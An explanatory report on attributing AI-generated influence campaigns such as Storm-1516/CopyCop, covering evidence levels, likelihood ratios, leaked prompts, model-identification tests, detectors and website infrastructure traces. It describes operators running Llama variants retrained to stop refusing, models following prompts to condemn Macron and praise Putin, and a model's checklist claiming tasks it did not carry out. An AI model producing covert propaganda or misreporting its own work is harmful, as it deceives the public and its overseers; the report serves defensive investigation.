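# Incidental traces and deliberate watermarks as evidence for attributing AI-generated influence campaigns

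## What it means to attribute a campaign

An influence operation, or influence campaign, is a coordinated and deceptive effort to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind it. Its usual tools are fake news sites, invented personas and networks of accounts that repost one another. The operator runs the campaign on behalf of a sponsor, which may be a state, company or person. The two are sometimes the same, as when an intelligence service uses its own staff, but many sponsors hire contractors, partly so they can deny involvement. Attribution means establishing who is responsible.

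Generative AI has made these campaigns cheaper to run. The EEAS (2026), the European Union's diplomatic service, found that 147 of the 540 incidents it analysed for 2025 involved AI tools, up from 41 the year before. Much of the output is crude. *Cheap Tricks*, a study for the analysis firm Graphika (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), found that researchers can easily spot signs of inauthenticity in AI-assisted campaigns but can identify the likely operators or sponsors only in some cases.

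### Levels of attribution

"Attribution" covers five separate questions, which an invented case helps to distinguish. A website called the Lakeside Courier poses as a small-town newspaper and publishes an article accusing the mayor of taking bribes over a new dam. Suppose every fact about the article eventually became known.

| Level | Question | Answer in the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Is the article AI-generated? | Yes, a language model wrote it |
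| Model | Which model made it? | A commercial model that runs on its developer's servers |
| Account | Which account requested it? | One that somebody opened in March with a throwaway email address |
| Operator | Who ran the campaign? | Three employees of a marketing firm, Brightwater |
| Sponsor | On whose behalf? | The water ministry of the country downstream |

Answering the question at one level of attribution does little to answer it at the next. Honest newspapers also use language models, so AI-generated text does not prove deceit. Millions of people may use the same model, so knowing the model does not identify the user. The account might belong to a freelancer who writes for several clients, and Brightwater has other customers besides the ministry. Investigators can also skip levels. A disgruntled employee could give a reporter the ministry's contract even if nobody knows which model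 wrote the article.

A second site, the Valley Tribune, runs similar stories about the dam. Investigators need grounds for treating the two sites as one campaign before they can ask who operated it. Linking the sites lets evidence about one count towards conclusions about the other. If the Courier's text contains traces of a particular model and the Tribune's registration lists Brightwater, those findings can be combined only if the link is sound.

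The EEAS uses the term "information manipulation set" for behaviours, tools and resources that analysts presume to come from one actor, even if the actor's identity is unknown. One such set is Storm-1516, also called CopyCop. Both the EEAS and Sadek and Fulde-Hardy treat it as one operation. The EEAS classes it as Russia-aligned but unattributed, while Sadek and Fulde-Hardy report links to a Moscow think tank and to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency.

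Public statements attributing campaigns vary in precision, and *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations* (Smith, Pamment and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four degrees. The vaguest wording, "actors based in" a country, identifies only a territory. "Individuals associated with" an organisation, such as an army, leaves open whether the government wanted the work done. A firmer statement ties the organisation to the government, for instance through a procurement contract, and the most precise names the people involved and the authority they served.

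Smith and colleagues grade state sponsorship on a ten-stage scale that Jason Healey devised for cyberattacks, running from states that prohibit the activity to states that carry it out with their own staff. If the downstream ministry's officials only repeated the Courier's stories, the campaign would be "state-encouraged". Informal contacts with Brightwater would suggest "state-shaped", and covert technical help would suggest "state-coordinated". "State-ordered" requires proof of direct command, which outsiders seldom get.

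### Three sources of evidence

Incidental traces are clues that an operator leaves by accident. In a prompt leak, for example, an employee pastes a model's reply into the Courier's page and forgets to delete its opening remark about the instructions. An operator may also leave a trace by running several sites on one advertising account to save money. Anyone who sees the page in time can read these traces. A prompt leak can help show whether a model wrote the text, while a shared account can help link sites to each other and may lead to a person. Both depend on carelessness, and a rival can imitate them. A false clue left on purpose to make a campaign look like someone else's work is called a planted trace.

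Deliberate marks are signals that a toolmaker or publisher adds to show where content came from. A watermark is a hidden statistical signal in text, images, audio or video that a detector can read. A signed provenance record is cryptographically signed metadata about a file's origin and edits, usually in the C2PA format marketed as Content Credentials. A mark could show that the Courier's picture of the mayor came from a certain company's image generator, but it would not ordinarily show who asked for the picture. A missing mark means little, since many tools add none.

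Provider records are the prompts, outputs and account data that a company holds when it runs a model for customers. They are the most direct evidence for attribution at the account level. The company can search its logs for the Courier's article and then look at what else the same customer requested. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, so if Brightwater does this, the developer has no such logs. Outsiders can rarely inspect a company's logs, so they have to trust its description of them.

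### Technical, behavioural and contextual evidence

Investigators already had a way of sorting evidence before generative AI became common. *Attributing Information Influence Operations* (Pamment and Smith, 2022), a joint report for a NATO-accredited centre in Riga and a centre on hybrid threats in Helsinki, divides evidence into three kinds. Technical evidence consists of digital traces such as domain registrations, IP addresses (the network addresses of servers and devices) and payments. Behavioural evidence is about how accounts act, such as when they post, what they copy and whom they amplify. Contextual evidence covers the content and its political setting, including who benefits. Each kind can come from open sources, a company's proprietary data or classified intelligence. The report adds a legal and ethical assessment of whether to publish an accusation at all, given the risks of libel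 or reprisal.

In the invented case, the advertising account shared by the Courier and the Tribune is open technical evidence. If both sites publish the same story within two minutes of each other, the timing is behavioural evidence. Their fixation on a dam that the downstream country opposes is contextual evidence. A watermark reading would be technical. An AI company's login data would also be technical, but proprietary, and the hours when the customer is active would be behavioural.

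Contextual evidence is the easiest to gather and the riskiest to rely on. Pamment and Smith reviewed 59 published reports on influence operations and found that 83 percent analyzed the geopolitical context, while 15 percent looked up who owned a domain. They warn that asking who benefits can mislead, because an operator can design a campaign to look like someone else's. Microsoft's *An attribution model for influence operations* (2023), which adapts their framework, adds that several countries often have similar priorities, so a motive seldom points to only one of them.

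Companies hold the better technical evidence. Of the 59 reports, 26 repeated someone else's attribution, ten added evidence to one, and 19 made their own. Pamment and Smith call most attributions "inherited", meaning that a social media platform names the culprit from data it does not publish, and researchers then illustrate the finding with public posts. They cite a report in which Graphika could not independently verify a platform's attribution to Russian military intelligence. Outsiders have much the same difficulty verifying AI companies' disclosures.

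*A Framework for Attribution of Information Influence Operations* (Palmertz, Isaksson and Pamment, 2025) updated the scheme for an EU research project. In a later talk, Palmertz said the updated scheme rests on triangulation, meaning that analysts must gather and compare all three kinds of evidence.

The EEAS classifies the channels that spread the material by how close they are to a state. Official channels and state-controlled outlets are overt. State-linked channels conceal their ties to the state. State-aligned channels behave like the others, but nobody has shown that they are connected to a state. According to EUvsDisinfo, the EEAS's disinformation project, analysts can attribute the first three classes to a state but not necessarily the last, which is by far the largest. The EEAS puts the state-aligned share at 86 percent of the 3,000 most active channels of 2025 in one chart and at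 91 percent in another passage. It attributed 29 percent of incidents to Russia and 6 percent to China. The other 65 percent remain unattributed, though they show signs of coordination with Russian or Chinese infrastructure.

### Confidence in graded words

Because proof is rare, investigators grade their confidence in their conclusions, using terms taken from intelligence work. Under Microsoft's definitions, high confidence generally means that the judgment rests on high-quality information but could still be wrong. Moderate confidence means that the information is credible and plausible but too limited or not corroborated enough for high confidence. Low confidence means that the information is questionable, fragmentary or poorly corroborated.

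These definitions grade the information behind a judgment, whereas other scales grade the probability that the judgment is true. On the British government's "probability yardstick", for example, "highly likely" means 80 to 90 percent and "unlikely" means 25 to 35 percent. The two kinds of scale are easy to confuse. In a table comparing several scales, Smith and colleagues list Microsoft's "high confidence" as 60 to 79 out of 100, with a "very high" grade above it, but Microsoft's own paper has only three grades and no numbers. Someone who reads "high confidence" in a press release could reasonably take it to mean 65 percent or 95 percent. Smith and colleagues argue that defining each grade explicitly matters more than the choice of scale.

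They also advise analysts to report a range, since confidence differs within one network. It may be high for an official embassy account and low for the anonymous accounts that repost it. Confidence also differs between levels of attribution. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy assess location and AI use separately when they write that Falsos Amigos, a set of 11 web domains that recycled Chinese state television, was "very likely" located in China and "almost certainly" used AI.

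### How much a clue is worth

Graded words convey a conclusion without showing how far any one clue should move it. The likelihood ratio measures that. It is the probability of finding the evidence if a hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of finding it if the hypothesis is false. Multiplying the odds before the evidence (the prior odds) by the ratio gives the odds afterwards:

odds afterwards = prior odds × likelihood ratio

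The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose that one in every 10,000 pairs of sites like the Courier and the Tribune shares an operator, so the prior odds that these two do are 1 to 9,999. Both sites use the same commercial page theme, a ready-made design that anyone can buy. If 80 percent of pairs with a common operator share a theme, and 4 percent of unrelated pairs do, the likelihood ratio is 0.80 ÷ 0.04 = 20. The odds rise to 20 to 9,999, a probability of about 0.2 percent. A common operator is now about twenty times as likely as before but still very improbable.

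Suppose next that both sites also send their advertising income to one account. Half of all pairs with a common operator do this, and only one unrelated pair in 100,000, which makes the ratio 50,000. Counting through a million pairs shows the effect:

| Evidence found | Of 100 pairs with a common operator | Of 999,900 unrelated pairs | Probability of a common operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared theme | 80 | 39,996 | 0.2% |
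| Shared advertising account | 50 | 10 | 83% |
| Both, if independent | 40 | 0.4 | 99% |

The one-in-100,000 figure is a false-positive rate, the share of unrelated items that a test wrongly flags. Even at that low rate, one in six of the pairs that share an account is unrelated, because unrelated pairs are so numerous.

The last row of the table holds only if the two clues are independent, meaning that unrelated sites with the same advertising account are no more likely than other unrelated sites to have the same theme. They may well be more likely, because a web agency could use one theme for many clients' sites and run their advertising through its own account, so that unrelated clients would share both. In that case, once an investigator knows about the shared account, the shared theme adds almost no evidence, and the probability stays near 83 percent.

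Campaigns run by different operators can overlap because they use the same commercial supplier. The EEAS found one network of fake accounts on X boosting material from both the Russia-aligned Operation Overload and the China-aligned Spamouflage. It concluded that different customers can hire the same network. An analyst who took shared amplifiers as proof of a common operator would have mistaken the two campaigns for one.

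Forgery also weakens a clue by making it more common among unrelated sites. Anyone can copy an advertising code from a page's public source. If copying led one in every 1,000 pairs of unrelated sites to share a code, the ratio would drop from 50,000 to 500 and the probability from 83 percent to about 5 percent.

Practitioners rarely write such ratios down, but some of their rules approximate them. Smith and colleagues describe how the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, traced substitute websites for the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik after the EU banned the outlets. Its analysts accepted a domain only if it matched on at least two technical indicators, such as an IP address and a tracking code. This rule guards against coincidence as long as the indicators are independent. Two indicators that come with the same hosting package provide little more evidence than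 one.

Smith and colleagues have a weaker case on fondfbr.ru, the domain of a foundation set up by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group. The domain's IP address also hosts about 1,700 other sites, which they interpret as a sign of infrastructure for coordinated operations. They concede that no single indicator in the case proves coordination or state affiliation. But unrelated sites routinely share an address on cheap hosting, and most of the roughly 1.4 million pairs among these 1,700 sites presumably have no connection. The shared address is therefore weak evidence, and the known tie to Prigozhin is much stronger.

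### Two senses of durability

Evidence can be durable in two unrelated ways, one of which is surviving in a particular item. The Courier's leaked prompt disappears when an editor corrects the page, unless somebody has archived it, and a screenshot of a picture does not keep its metadata. Pamment and Smith note that when a platform takes down a network, most researchers cannot check the attribution unless they had already downloaded the posts.

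Durability can also mean that a method still works once operators know about it. An archived copy of the leaked prompt will be readable for years, but after one news story about it, Brightwater could start searching its drafts for such phrases. A signed record is easily lost from a file, but its signature can be checked just as well when everyone knows how the check is done. According to Pamment and Smith, platforms defend secrecy by arguing that publishing their data would teach adversaries how to avoid detection. Methods can also fail without the operator doing anything. Smith and colleagues report that platforms restricted outside access to their data in 2024 and 2025, which hampered investigators who work from open sources.

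## Traces that models leave in published text

A fake news site needs a steady supply of articles, which a short script can provide. The script copies a story from a real outlet, sends it to a language model with instructions for rewriting it, and posts the reply through publishing software such as WordPress. The method is cheap because nobody has to read the result, but this is also why instructions and stray remarks reach the public.

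A simple script publishes the model's whole reply as the article. But developers train chat models to hold conversations, so a reply may open by restating the request or close with a remark about how the model carried it out. If the script copies a cookie notice or paywall message instead of the story, the reply may be a request for the missing text, which the script then publishes under a headline. It publishes refusals the same way. Operators can reduce the problem by asking for JSON, a format with separate labelled fields for headline and body, but weaker models do not always produce it correctly.

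### Leaked prompts on CopyCop's sites

CopyCop, the network of fake news sites that Storm-1516 uses, ran a pipeline of this kind. Researchers at Clemson University spotted it first, and the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future then traced twelve sites that posed as American, British and French outlets in *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale* (2024). By March 2024 the sites had published more than 19,000 articles, and each seemed to upload automatically every 60 minutes.

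More than 90 articles on one site, which posed as a British outlet, contained the same instruction for the model to rewrite the text "taking a conservative stance against the liberal policies of the Macron administration" and side with working-class French citizens. The operators had taken all of these articles from two French outlets, La Croix and TV5Monde. On another site, a story from the Russian newspaper Gazeta ended with a note that the summary had a conservative tone, "as requested by the user". A third leftover passage listed whom to favour (Republicans, Donald Trump, Ron DeSantis, Robert F. Kennedy Jr and Russia) and whom to disparage, including Democrats, Joe Biden and big corporations. Recorded Future judged from other markers in the text that the network was very likely using OpenAI's models.

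Leftovers like these are very strong evidence at the content level, because hardly any human author ends a news story with a note about the tone a user requested. They also show what the operator asked for, which no watermark or detector can do. Without the prompt, the slant in an article about Macron could have come from model drift or from a source that was already slanted.

The value of these traces for linking sites depends on their wording. An instruction as specific as the one about Macron would be good grounds for linking two sites, unless both had bought their articles from the same supplier. A stock phrase such as "an AI language model" appears on spam sites of every kind, so it isn't evidence that two sites are connected. Recorded Future linked its twelve sites mainly through shared security certificates, page themes, invented personas and servers. The prompts showed how the operators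 made the articles, but none contained an operator's name.

### Leaks across 84 French sites

Two years later, a much larger study of the same network, *Propaganda Forensics* (Icard, Vuichard and colleagues, 2026), collected 2,646 French articles from 84 of the network's sites, covering December 2024 to December 2025. The researchers found the sites through disclosures by Recorded Future and by VIGINUM, the French government agency that tracks foreign digital interference. Many sites were already going offline, so the collection includes only what the researchers could still reach. It also relies on those two organisations for its attribution, so it cannot be used to test whether the 84 sites belong together.

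For comparison, Icard and colleagues took 2,385 human-written articles on similar topics from 12 sources in the French press group SIPA Ouest-France. They then used Qwen3.6-35B, an open-weight model, to flag anything in the campaign articles that looked like a leftover from generation. Each flagged article received one label for its dominant type of leak.

| Type of leak | Articles | Example |
|---|---|---|
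| The model's comments on its task | 115 | A note that the original article does not mention Macron |
| An adopted persona | 81 | "expert with over 30 years of experience" |
| Stray English in French text | 42 | "But may be que" |

Leaks appeared in 238 articles, or 9 percent of the collection, on 50 of the 84 sites. An investigator who looks at one article will therefore usually find nothing, but one who downloads a whole site has a good chance of finding a leak. The leaks are clustered. The median site has 25 articles, and if leaks were spread at random, about nine in ten sites of that size would contain at least one. Only six in ten sites did, and most of the persona leaks came from a single site. Perhaps the operators ran several versions of the pipeline, or cleaned some sites more carefully than others.

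Icard and colleagues did not check the labels against human judgments, and they describe the counts as approximate. Some labels look doubtful. One of their examples of stray English is "Subscribe to get the latest posts sent to your email", which they suggest a model may have produced from a template in its training data. But this is also the default text of a subscription box that Jetpack, a popular WordPress plug-in, adds to pages, so the collection software may have picked it up from the site. Hybrids such as "Toutef however" are harder to explain without a model. The labels can also miss AI-generated articles, since these may contain no leak.

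The most informative leak is a checklist at the top of an article about Ghislaine Maxwell, the associate of the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. In it the model went through ten instructions and noted how it had handled each one:

1. Extract the article.
2. Rewrite it in French.
3. Make it different but keep its substance and its people.
4. Leave out other media.
5. Condemn Macron.
6. Condemn Zelensky.
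7. Condemn Ukraine's military leadership.
8. Dwell on France's economic problems if the original mentions them.
9. Talk about Putin positively.
10. Leave out people whom the original does not mention.

The fourth instruction is to hide the source, and according to its output, the model removed references to Le Point and Britannica, among others. The next five instructions are to add political content, whatever the story is about.

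A checklist of this kind is the model's summary of its prompt. It is good evidence of what the operator asked for but poor evidence of what the model did. The article below the checklist does praise Putin, as the checklist reports, by crediting the "master of the Kremlin" with a clear-sighted vision. The checklist also marks the condemnation of Macron as done and quotes the words "we firmly oppose" as proof. In the article, however, those words introduce an attack on conspiracy theories, and Macron's name never appears.

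Icard and colleagues tested whether the same instructions had shaped the other articles by looking for the instructions' expected effects across the whole collection, using measures they had defined independently of the checklist.

| Instruction | Measure | Human-written press | Campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract the article and reword it | Articles that share over half their sentences with another article | 2.5% | 10% |
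| Leave out other media | Quoted sentences as a share of all sentences | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Condemn Macron, Zelensky and Ukraine's military | Subjectivity score | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Condemn Macron, Zelensky and Ukraine's military | Objectivity score | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| Dwell on economic problems | Negative tone | Lower and stable | Higher and rising towards the end |

They did not test the instructions about Putin and about unmentioned people. They take the agreement as a sign that the pipeline produced at least part of the difference between the two collections. They also concede that the collections differ in several ways, since one is human-written, mainstream and from 12 sources, while the other is AI-generated, propagandist and from 84 sites.

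The agreement hardly raises the odds that one checklist governed the whole collection, because propaganda written by hand would also be more opinionated and more negative, with fewer quotations. Sentence overlap shows that the sites recycled text, but a human team can do that by pasting, and even the human-written press has some overlap, perhaps because newspapers share agency copy. The case that a model wrote these articles therefore rests on the leaks.

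### From leaked remarks to a model's name

Leaks seldom reveal which model produced a text. By the time Recorded Future re-examined the CopyCop network in *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), the operators had switched to models on their own servers. The company identified two candidates, Dolphin (dolphin-2.9-llama3-8b) and Lexi (Llama-3-8B-Lexi-Uncensored). Both are "uncensored" variants of Llama 3, Meta's open-weight model, retrained to stop refusing requests.

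The reasoning began with a February 2025 article on one of the American sites. It contained a leaked line of model output that gave January 2023 as the model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data stops. This date differs between models.

Recorded Future then examined John Mark Dougan, an American who fled to Russia in 2016 and who, it judged, very likely runs the sites. At a round table in Moscow in January 2025, Dougan said he had asked the state news agency TASS for articles to use in retraining Western models, and he mentioned an uncensored version of Llama. A French television interview showed one of his scripts on screen, which used Ollama, a program for running open-weight models on one's own machine. A web domain tied to Dougan also hosted a login page for Open WebUI, a chat interface for such models. The Washington Post had already reported that his servers ran an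 uncensored Llama 3.

Recorded Future narrowed "an uncensored Llama" to two named models by looking up which uncensored versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama were most popular on Ollama and on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models.

These clues differ in strength. Dougan's remarks and the script are decent evidence that he ran some version of Llama locally, although he is an interested witness who has also set up a parody site to mock an organisation that investigated him. The cutoff date is weak evidence, because Recorded Future matched January 2023 to a model with a cutoff of March 2023 and acknowledged that models often misstate the date. It also called that model Llama 3.1, whose cutoff is December 2023. The March 2023 cutoff belongs to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, from which both candidates descend, so the error does not affect the conclusion. Popularity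 only shows which variants were likely before anyone looked at the evidence. Recorded Future also describes the two models as "likely" in use in its key findings but "potentially" in use in its detailed analysis.

Only one of these clues came from published articles. The rest came from watching a man who was already a suspect, so investigators started with the operator and inferred which model he used.

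### The rewriting test

Icard and colleagues wanted to check the Llama claim from the articles alone. They used Raidar, a method that Chengzhi Mao and colleagues published in 2024. Raidar relies on the fact that a language model asked to polish a text tends to replace wording to which it assigns a low probability with more probable wording. Text from a model already consists of probable wording, so it is edited less than human prose, which contains more unusual choices.

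The test therefore needs no access to the suspected model's internals or logs. The researcher asks a model to rewrite a text, counts the changes, and converts the count into a similarity score:

similarity = 1 − (edit distance ÷ length of the longer text)

The edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, between two texts is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. Suppose the original is "The mayor denies it." and the model returns "The mayor denied it." One character out of 20 has changed, so the similarity is 0.95. If the model returns "The mayor rejects it.", the distance is 5 and the longer text has 21 characters, so the similarity is 0.76.

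Icard and colleagues had seven models rewrite the campaign articles and human-written press articles. Three were the Llama models that Recorded Future had implicated in its report, and the other four, which nobody suspected, were for comparison. Each model rewrote every article under seven French instructions, such as "Polish this text in French", and the researchers averaged the seven scores. If a suspected model had written the campaign articles, it should have edited them less than it edited the press articles. The runs took about 670 hours on high-end graphics processors.

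| Rewriting model | Family | Suspected? | Edited campaign articles less than the press? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Llama | Yes | Yes |
| Dolphin | Llama | Yes | Yes |
| Lexi | Llama | Yes | Yes |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Mistral | No | Yes, with the largest gap |
| Zephyr-7B | Mistral | No | Yes |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | Qwen | No | No significant difference |
| Gemma-2-9B | Gemma | No | No, it edited them more |

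All three suspected models passed the test, and Icard and colleagues conclude that this supports Recorded Future's attribution to the Llama 3 family. But two models outside that family also passed, and one of them had the largest gap of all. Icard and colleagues suggest that Mistral models may also have been involved, or that the Llama and Mistral families share a signal, so the test cannot tell them apart.

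How much this supports Llama depends on what the test measures. If it measures only that models edit AI-generated text less than human text, a gap for Llama is evidence that some model wrote the articles, and any other model should show a gap too. Gemma and Qwen did not, so something besides authorship must affect the scores, and the many differences between the two collections are obvious candidates. If a model edits its own text least, the largest gap should identify the author, and the data favour Mistral over the suspected models.

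Trying to identify which model wrote a text by having candidate models rewrite it did badly in a direct test. In *A Comprehensive Dataset for Human vs. AI Generated Text Detection*, Roy, Singh and colleagues (2025) assembled about 73,000 texts, pairing New York Times articles with versions by six models. They had each model rewrite a text and named the one that changed it least as the author. The paper reports an accuracy of 5.04 percent, which would be worse than random guessing. *Findings of the Counter Turing Test* (Roy, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on a competition built around the same data, gives the same figure as an F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that is lowered by both missed texts and false matches. Variants of the rule scored up to 0.09, while naming the same model every time would score about 0.05. One possible explanation is that some models edit any text lightly,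 so the rule would pick the lightest editor instead of the author.

Icard and colleagues avoid part of this problem by comparing how one model treats two collections, but it returns when they compare the size of the gap between collections across models. It would have helped to calibrate the test by having each of the seven models write French articles, running those through it, and checking whether the pattern for known Llama text resembled the pattern for the campaign, but they did not do this.

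The five passes are also closer to two independent observations than to five, because Dolphin and Lexi descend from Llama 3, and Zephyr from Mistral. The effect is small as well. Whether an article came from the campaign or the press explains about 2 percent of the variation in scores between articles, which is enough to detect across 5,000 articles but too little to be useful for judging a single article.

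The evidence makes a Llama 3 model a reasonable guess, mainly because of Dougan's remarks and his script. The rewriting test is consistent with that guess but adds little support. It could not identify the exact model, because it only ranks the candidates that researchers choose to run. If Dougan did retrain a model on TASS articles, the result may be a private variant that outsiders cannot include in the test.

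Other methods can identify models more accurately, as long as the model is familiar. The winning team in the competition that Roy and colleagues describe scored 0.95 at telling the six models apart. It had tens of thousands of labelled examples to learn from, but investigators of a live campaign seldom have any. *SlopShape* (Madler, 2026) correctly attributed 79 percent of company blog posts among five models and human authors, using the structure of the text rather than its vocabulary. Guessing would have achieved 17 percent.

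In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked leading models who wrote a text, without giving them a list of candidates. The best model named the right company for almost every text by Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, but for only 35 percent of texts from eight other developers. It named the exact model for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. The three strongest detectors attributed at least 89 percent of texts by two Chinese open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, to Anthropic's Claude. Desai and colleagues link this to reports that Chinese developers trained their models on Claude's output, a practice called distillation, which can pass one model's style to another. An investigator who relied on style could therefore blame the wrong company's model, especially when the true source is an open-weight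 model.

Even identifying the model with certainty would not identify the operator, since anyone can download Dolphin or Lexi. It could help only alongside other evidence, for instance if investigators found the same unusual variant on a server seized from a suspect.

### Detectors and writing style

When a text contains no leak, investigators can use AI-text detectors, which judge from style alone whether a model wrote it. Detectors now rarely flag human writing in English. Among 9,687 human-written English documents, Desai and colleagues found that the commercial detector Pangram flagged none and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon flagged one. Detection can be much less reliable in other languages. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, found that another detector, Binoculars, caught only about 15 percent of the non-English AI text in a benchmark test,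 and CopyCop publishes in French, Turkish and Swahili, among others. Detectors also disagree. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), GPTZero labelled as human 108 of 500 newspaper articles that Pangram had labelled AI. A flag also doesn't always mean that a model composed the text. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), neither detector flagged any research abstract from 2013 to 2015, but after a light AI edit Pangram flagged 64 percent of them and GPTZero 38 percent. When software reworked AI rewrites to sound human, both detectors caught fewer than 4 percent of them. Even a correct flag is weak evidence that a text belongs to a particular campaign, because Visokay and colleagues estimate that 24 percent of crawlable web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. If every page of a campaign is AI-generated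 and so is a quarter of everything else, a flag has a likelihood ratio of about 4, compared with 50,000 for the shared advertising account in the invented case.

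## Traces in websites, accounts and personas

An operator who checks every draft can keep leaked prompts out of the articles. But the site still needs a domain name, a server, a design and bylines, and the campaign usually needs social media accounts to spread its stories. Building all of this from scratch for dozens of sites is slow, so operators reuse parts. A shared part is good grounds for linking two sites if it is rare, but some parts appear on thousands of unrelated sites.

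The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), part of the Atlantic Council think tank, examined websites that spread Storm-1516's stories about Armenia before the country's June 2026 election. Its report, *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026), sorts the traces into three tiers.

| Tier | Traces | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Tracking codes, author accounts, email addresses, avatar profiles | Can form a cluster; hard to explain as coincidence |
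| Supporting | IP addresses, page themes, page structure, images | Can form a cluster |
| Context | Hosting companies, popular plug-ins, common server software | Can only reinforce other traces |

### How each trace arises and how common it is

A site that runs Google ads includes the ID of the AdSense account that receives the income. A site that uses Google Analytics includes a similar ID for its visitor statistics. Anyone can read both in the page's source. An operator with ten sites has good reason to use the same IDs on all of them, because the money and the statistics then arrive in one place.

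Papadogiannakis, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Google's Publisher-specific IDs to Detect Website Administration*, crawled the home pages of about 962,000 popular websites in 2021. About 10 percent had an AdSense number and 52 percent an Analytics number. Of the AdSense numbers, 87.8 percent appeared on a single site, so a match between two sites is unusual. The researchers also confirmed by hand that each of 112 groups of sites had a common owner. One group was more than 140 musicians' sites owned by subsidiaries of Warner Music Group.

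Unrelated sites can share a number. Some companies manage advertising for small publishers and put their own number on every client's site. Blogger, Google's blogging service, had its number on more than 364,000 sites. An investigator who finds a shared number therefore has to check how many other sites carry it.

Sites can also carry numbers that belong to someone else. Many publishers list their authorised advertising sellers in a public file called ads.txt. *The Inventory is Dark and Full of Misinformation* (2022) found that unrelated publishers widely share seller numbers, a practice called dark pooling, which helps misinformation sites sell advertising space that exchanges would otherwise reject. One seller number, owned by the advertising company 33Across, appeared on 28 misinformation sites. *Welcome to the Dark Side* (2023) adds that disreputable sites can copy a number without permission.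 A number that appears only in ads.txt is therefore weaker evidence than one in working code that sends data to Google on every visit.

Author accounts can reveal an email address. Many WordPress sites show author pictures through Gravatar, a service that attaches one picture to an email address across the web. The picture's link contains a hash of the address, a fixed-length code computed from it. Nobody can compute the address from the hash, but the same address always produces the same hash, so a match shows that two sites registered an author with the same email. An investigator can also test a guessed address by comparing its hash with the one in the link. A match between sites has few innocent explanations, though a web designer might leave the same administrator account on several clients' sites.

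IP addresses are much weaker evidence. Hoang, Niaki and colleagues (2020), in *The Web is Still Small After More Than a Decade*, looked up 8.6 million domains in 2019 and found that only 17.5 percent had an IPv4 address (the older and more common kind) to themselves. Another 20 percent shared one with more than 1,000 other domains, and the busiest address, which belongs to Google, served 382,000. Services such as Cloudflare also show their own address instead of that of a site's real server, so two of their customers can seem to share a server when they do not.

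A security certificate lets a browser check that it has reached the right site and encrypt the connection. One certificate can cover several domains, and public logs list nearly all certificates. If one certificate covers two fake news sites, the same party probably controlled both, unless a hosting company put unrelated customers on the same certificate.

A domain's WHOIS record contains the registration date and the contact details given to the registrar. Many records now show only the registrar or a privacy service instead of those details, but the date usually remains. Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders* (2024) identified 120 new CopyCop domains. The network had registered nearly all of them within three days, starting the day after the company published its first report on the network. A shared date alone proves little, because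 registrars add dozens of .com names every minute. It becomes useful when the domains also share a rarer trace, such as CopyCop's reused image files.

Registration, certificate and hosting data exist before a site publishes its first article. Hounsel, Holland and colleagues (2020) therefore used these data in *Identifying Disinformation Websites Using Infrastructure Features* to look for disinformation sites that had not yet reached readers.

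A shared theme is weak evidence, so investigators also compare how pages are built. A browser turns each page into a tree of nested elements (menus, columns, headings) called the document object model. DFRLab's software compares the trees of pages from two sites and scores the closest pair from 0 to 100. Unrelated sites typically score below 50. But two sites with the same theme start from much the same tree, so a shared theme and a high score are largely one piece of evidence.

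### Three groups of sites aimed at Armenia

The first group in DFRLab's study was twelve sites (thirteen in some passages) that posed as Armenian, French, Canadian and British outlets. Others had already associated the sites with Storm-1516, and DFRLab tested whether technical traces connected them to one another. None of the sites shared a tracking code, an author's email hash, an IP address or a certificate. DFRLab nevertheless placed ten in one cluster and found no infrastructure link for the other two.

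Most of the evidence for the cluster comes from the supporting tier. Nearly all the sites used Fox, a commercial WordPress theme. Armeniadaily.am and dailyarmenia.am had a structural similarity of 86.2 percent and shared a registered author. Armeniadaily.am was also 88.3 percent similar to a site posing as a Toronto newspaper and 81.1 percent similar to a French-language one. DFRLab concludes that the same actor or actors highly likely built and operated the sites.

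That is plausible, but the scores are weaker evidence than they look. DFRLab attributes the similarity to the same software, theme, plug-ins and theme settings. A fairer comparison would be with unrelated sites that also use Fox, which probably score well above 50. The shared author is a strong trace, but it links only one pair of sites. The case for a common operator therefore depends largely on the earlier attributions, which already made a link between these sites far more likely than one between two random sites.

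The two .am domains also show how old registration records can lead an investigator to blame an uninvolved former owner. Until 2019 one of them belonged to an Armenian news company and the other appears to have belonged to a travel agency. Somebody registered both again in late 2025 through an intermediary. The news company confirmed to DFRLab that it had given up its domain in February 2019.

Another clue was that articles on three of the sites were in fluent Armenian but contained stray Russian words, such as the verb for "stated" before a speaker's name. Some words mixed the two languages. For example, "штаб-квартիրում" ("in the headquarters") begins in Cyrillic as the Russian word for "headquarters" and finishes in Armenian letters with the Armenian ending for "in". DFRLab found nothing similar on the mainstream Armenian outlets in its sample.

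A human writer is unlikely to switch alphabets in the middle of a word, so these mixed-alphabet words are good evidence that software translated Russian text. One article also contained stray English and Chinese, which fits a multilingual language model. DFRLab describes this mechanism as suspected in its analysis, but in its conclusion it treats the words as confirmation that the operators are likely Russian speakers. The words are weaker evidence of that, because an Armenian operator could run Russian news stories through the same software.

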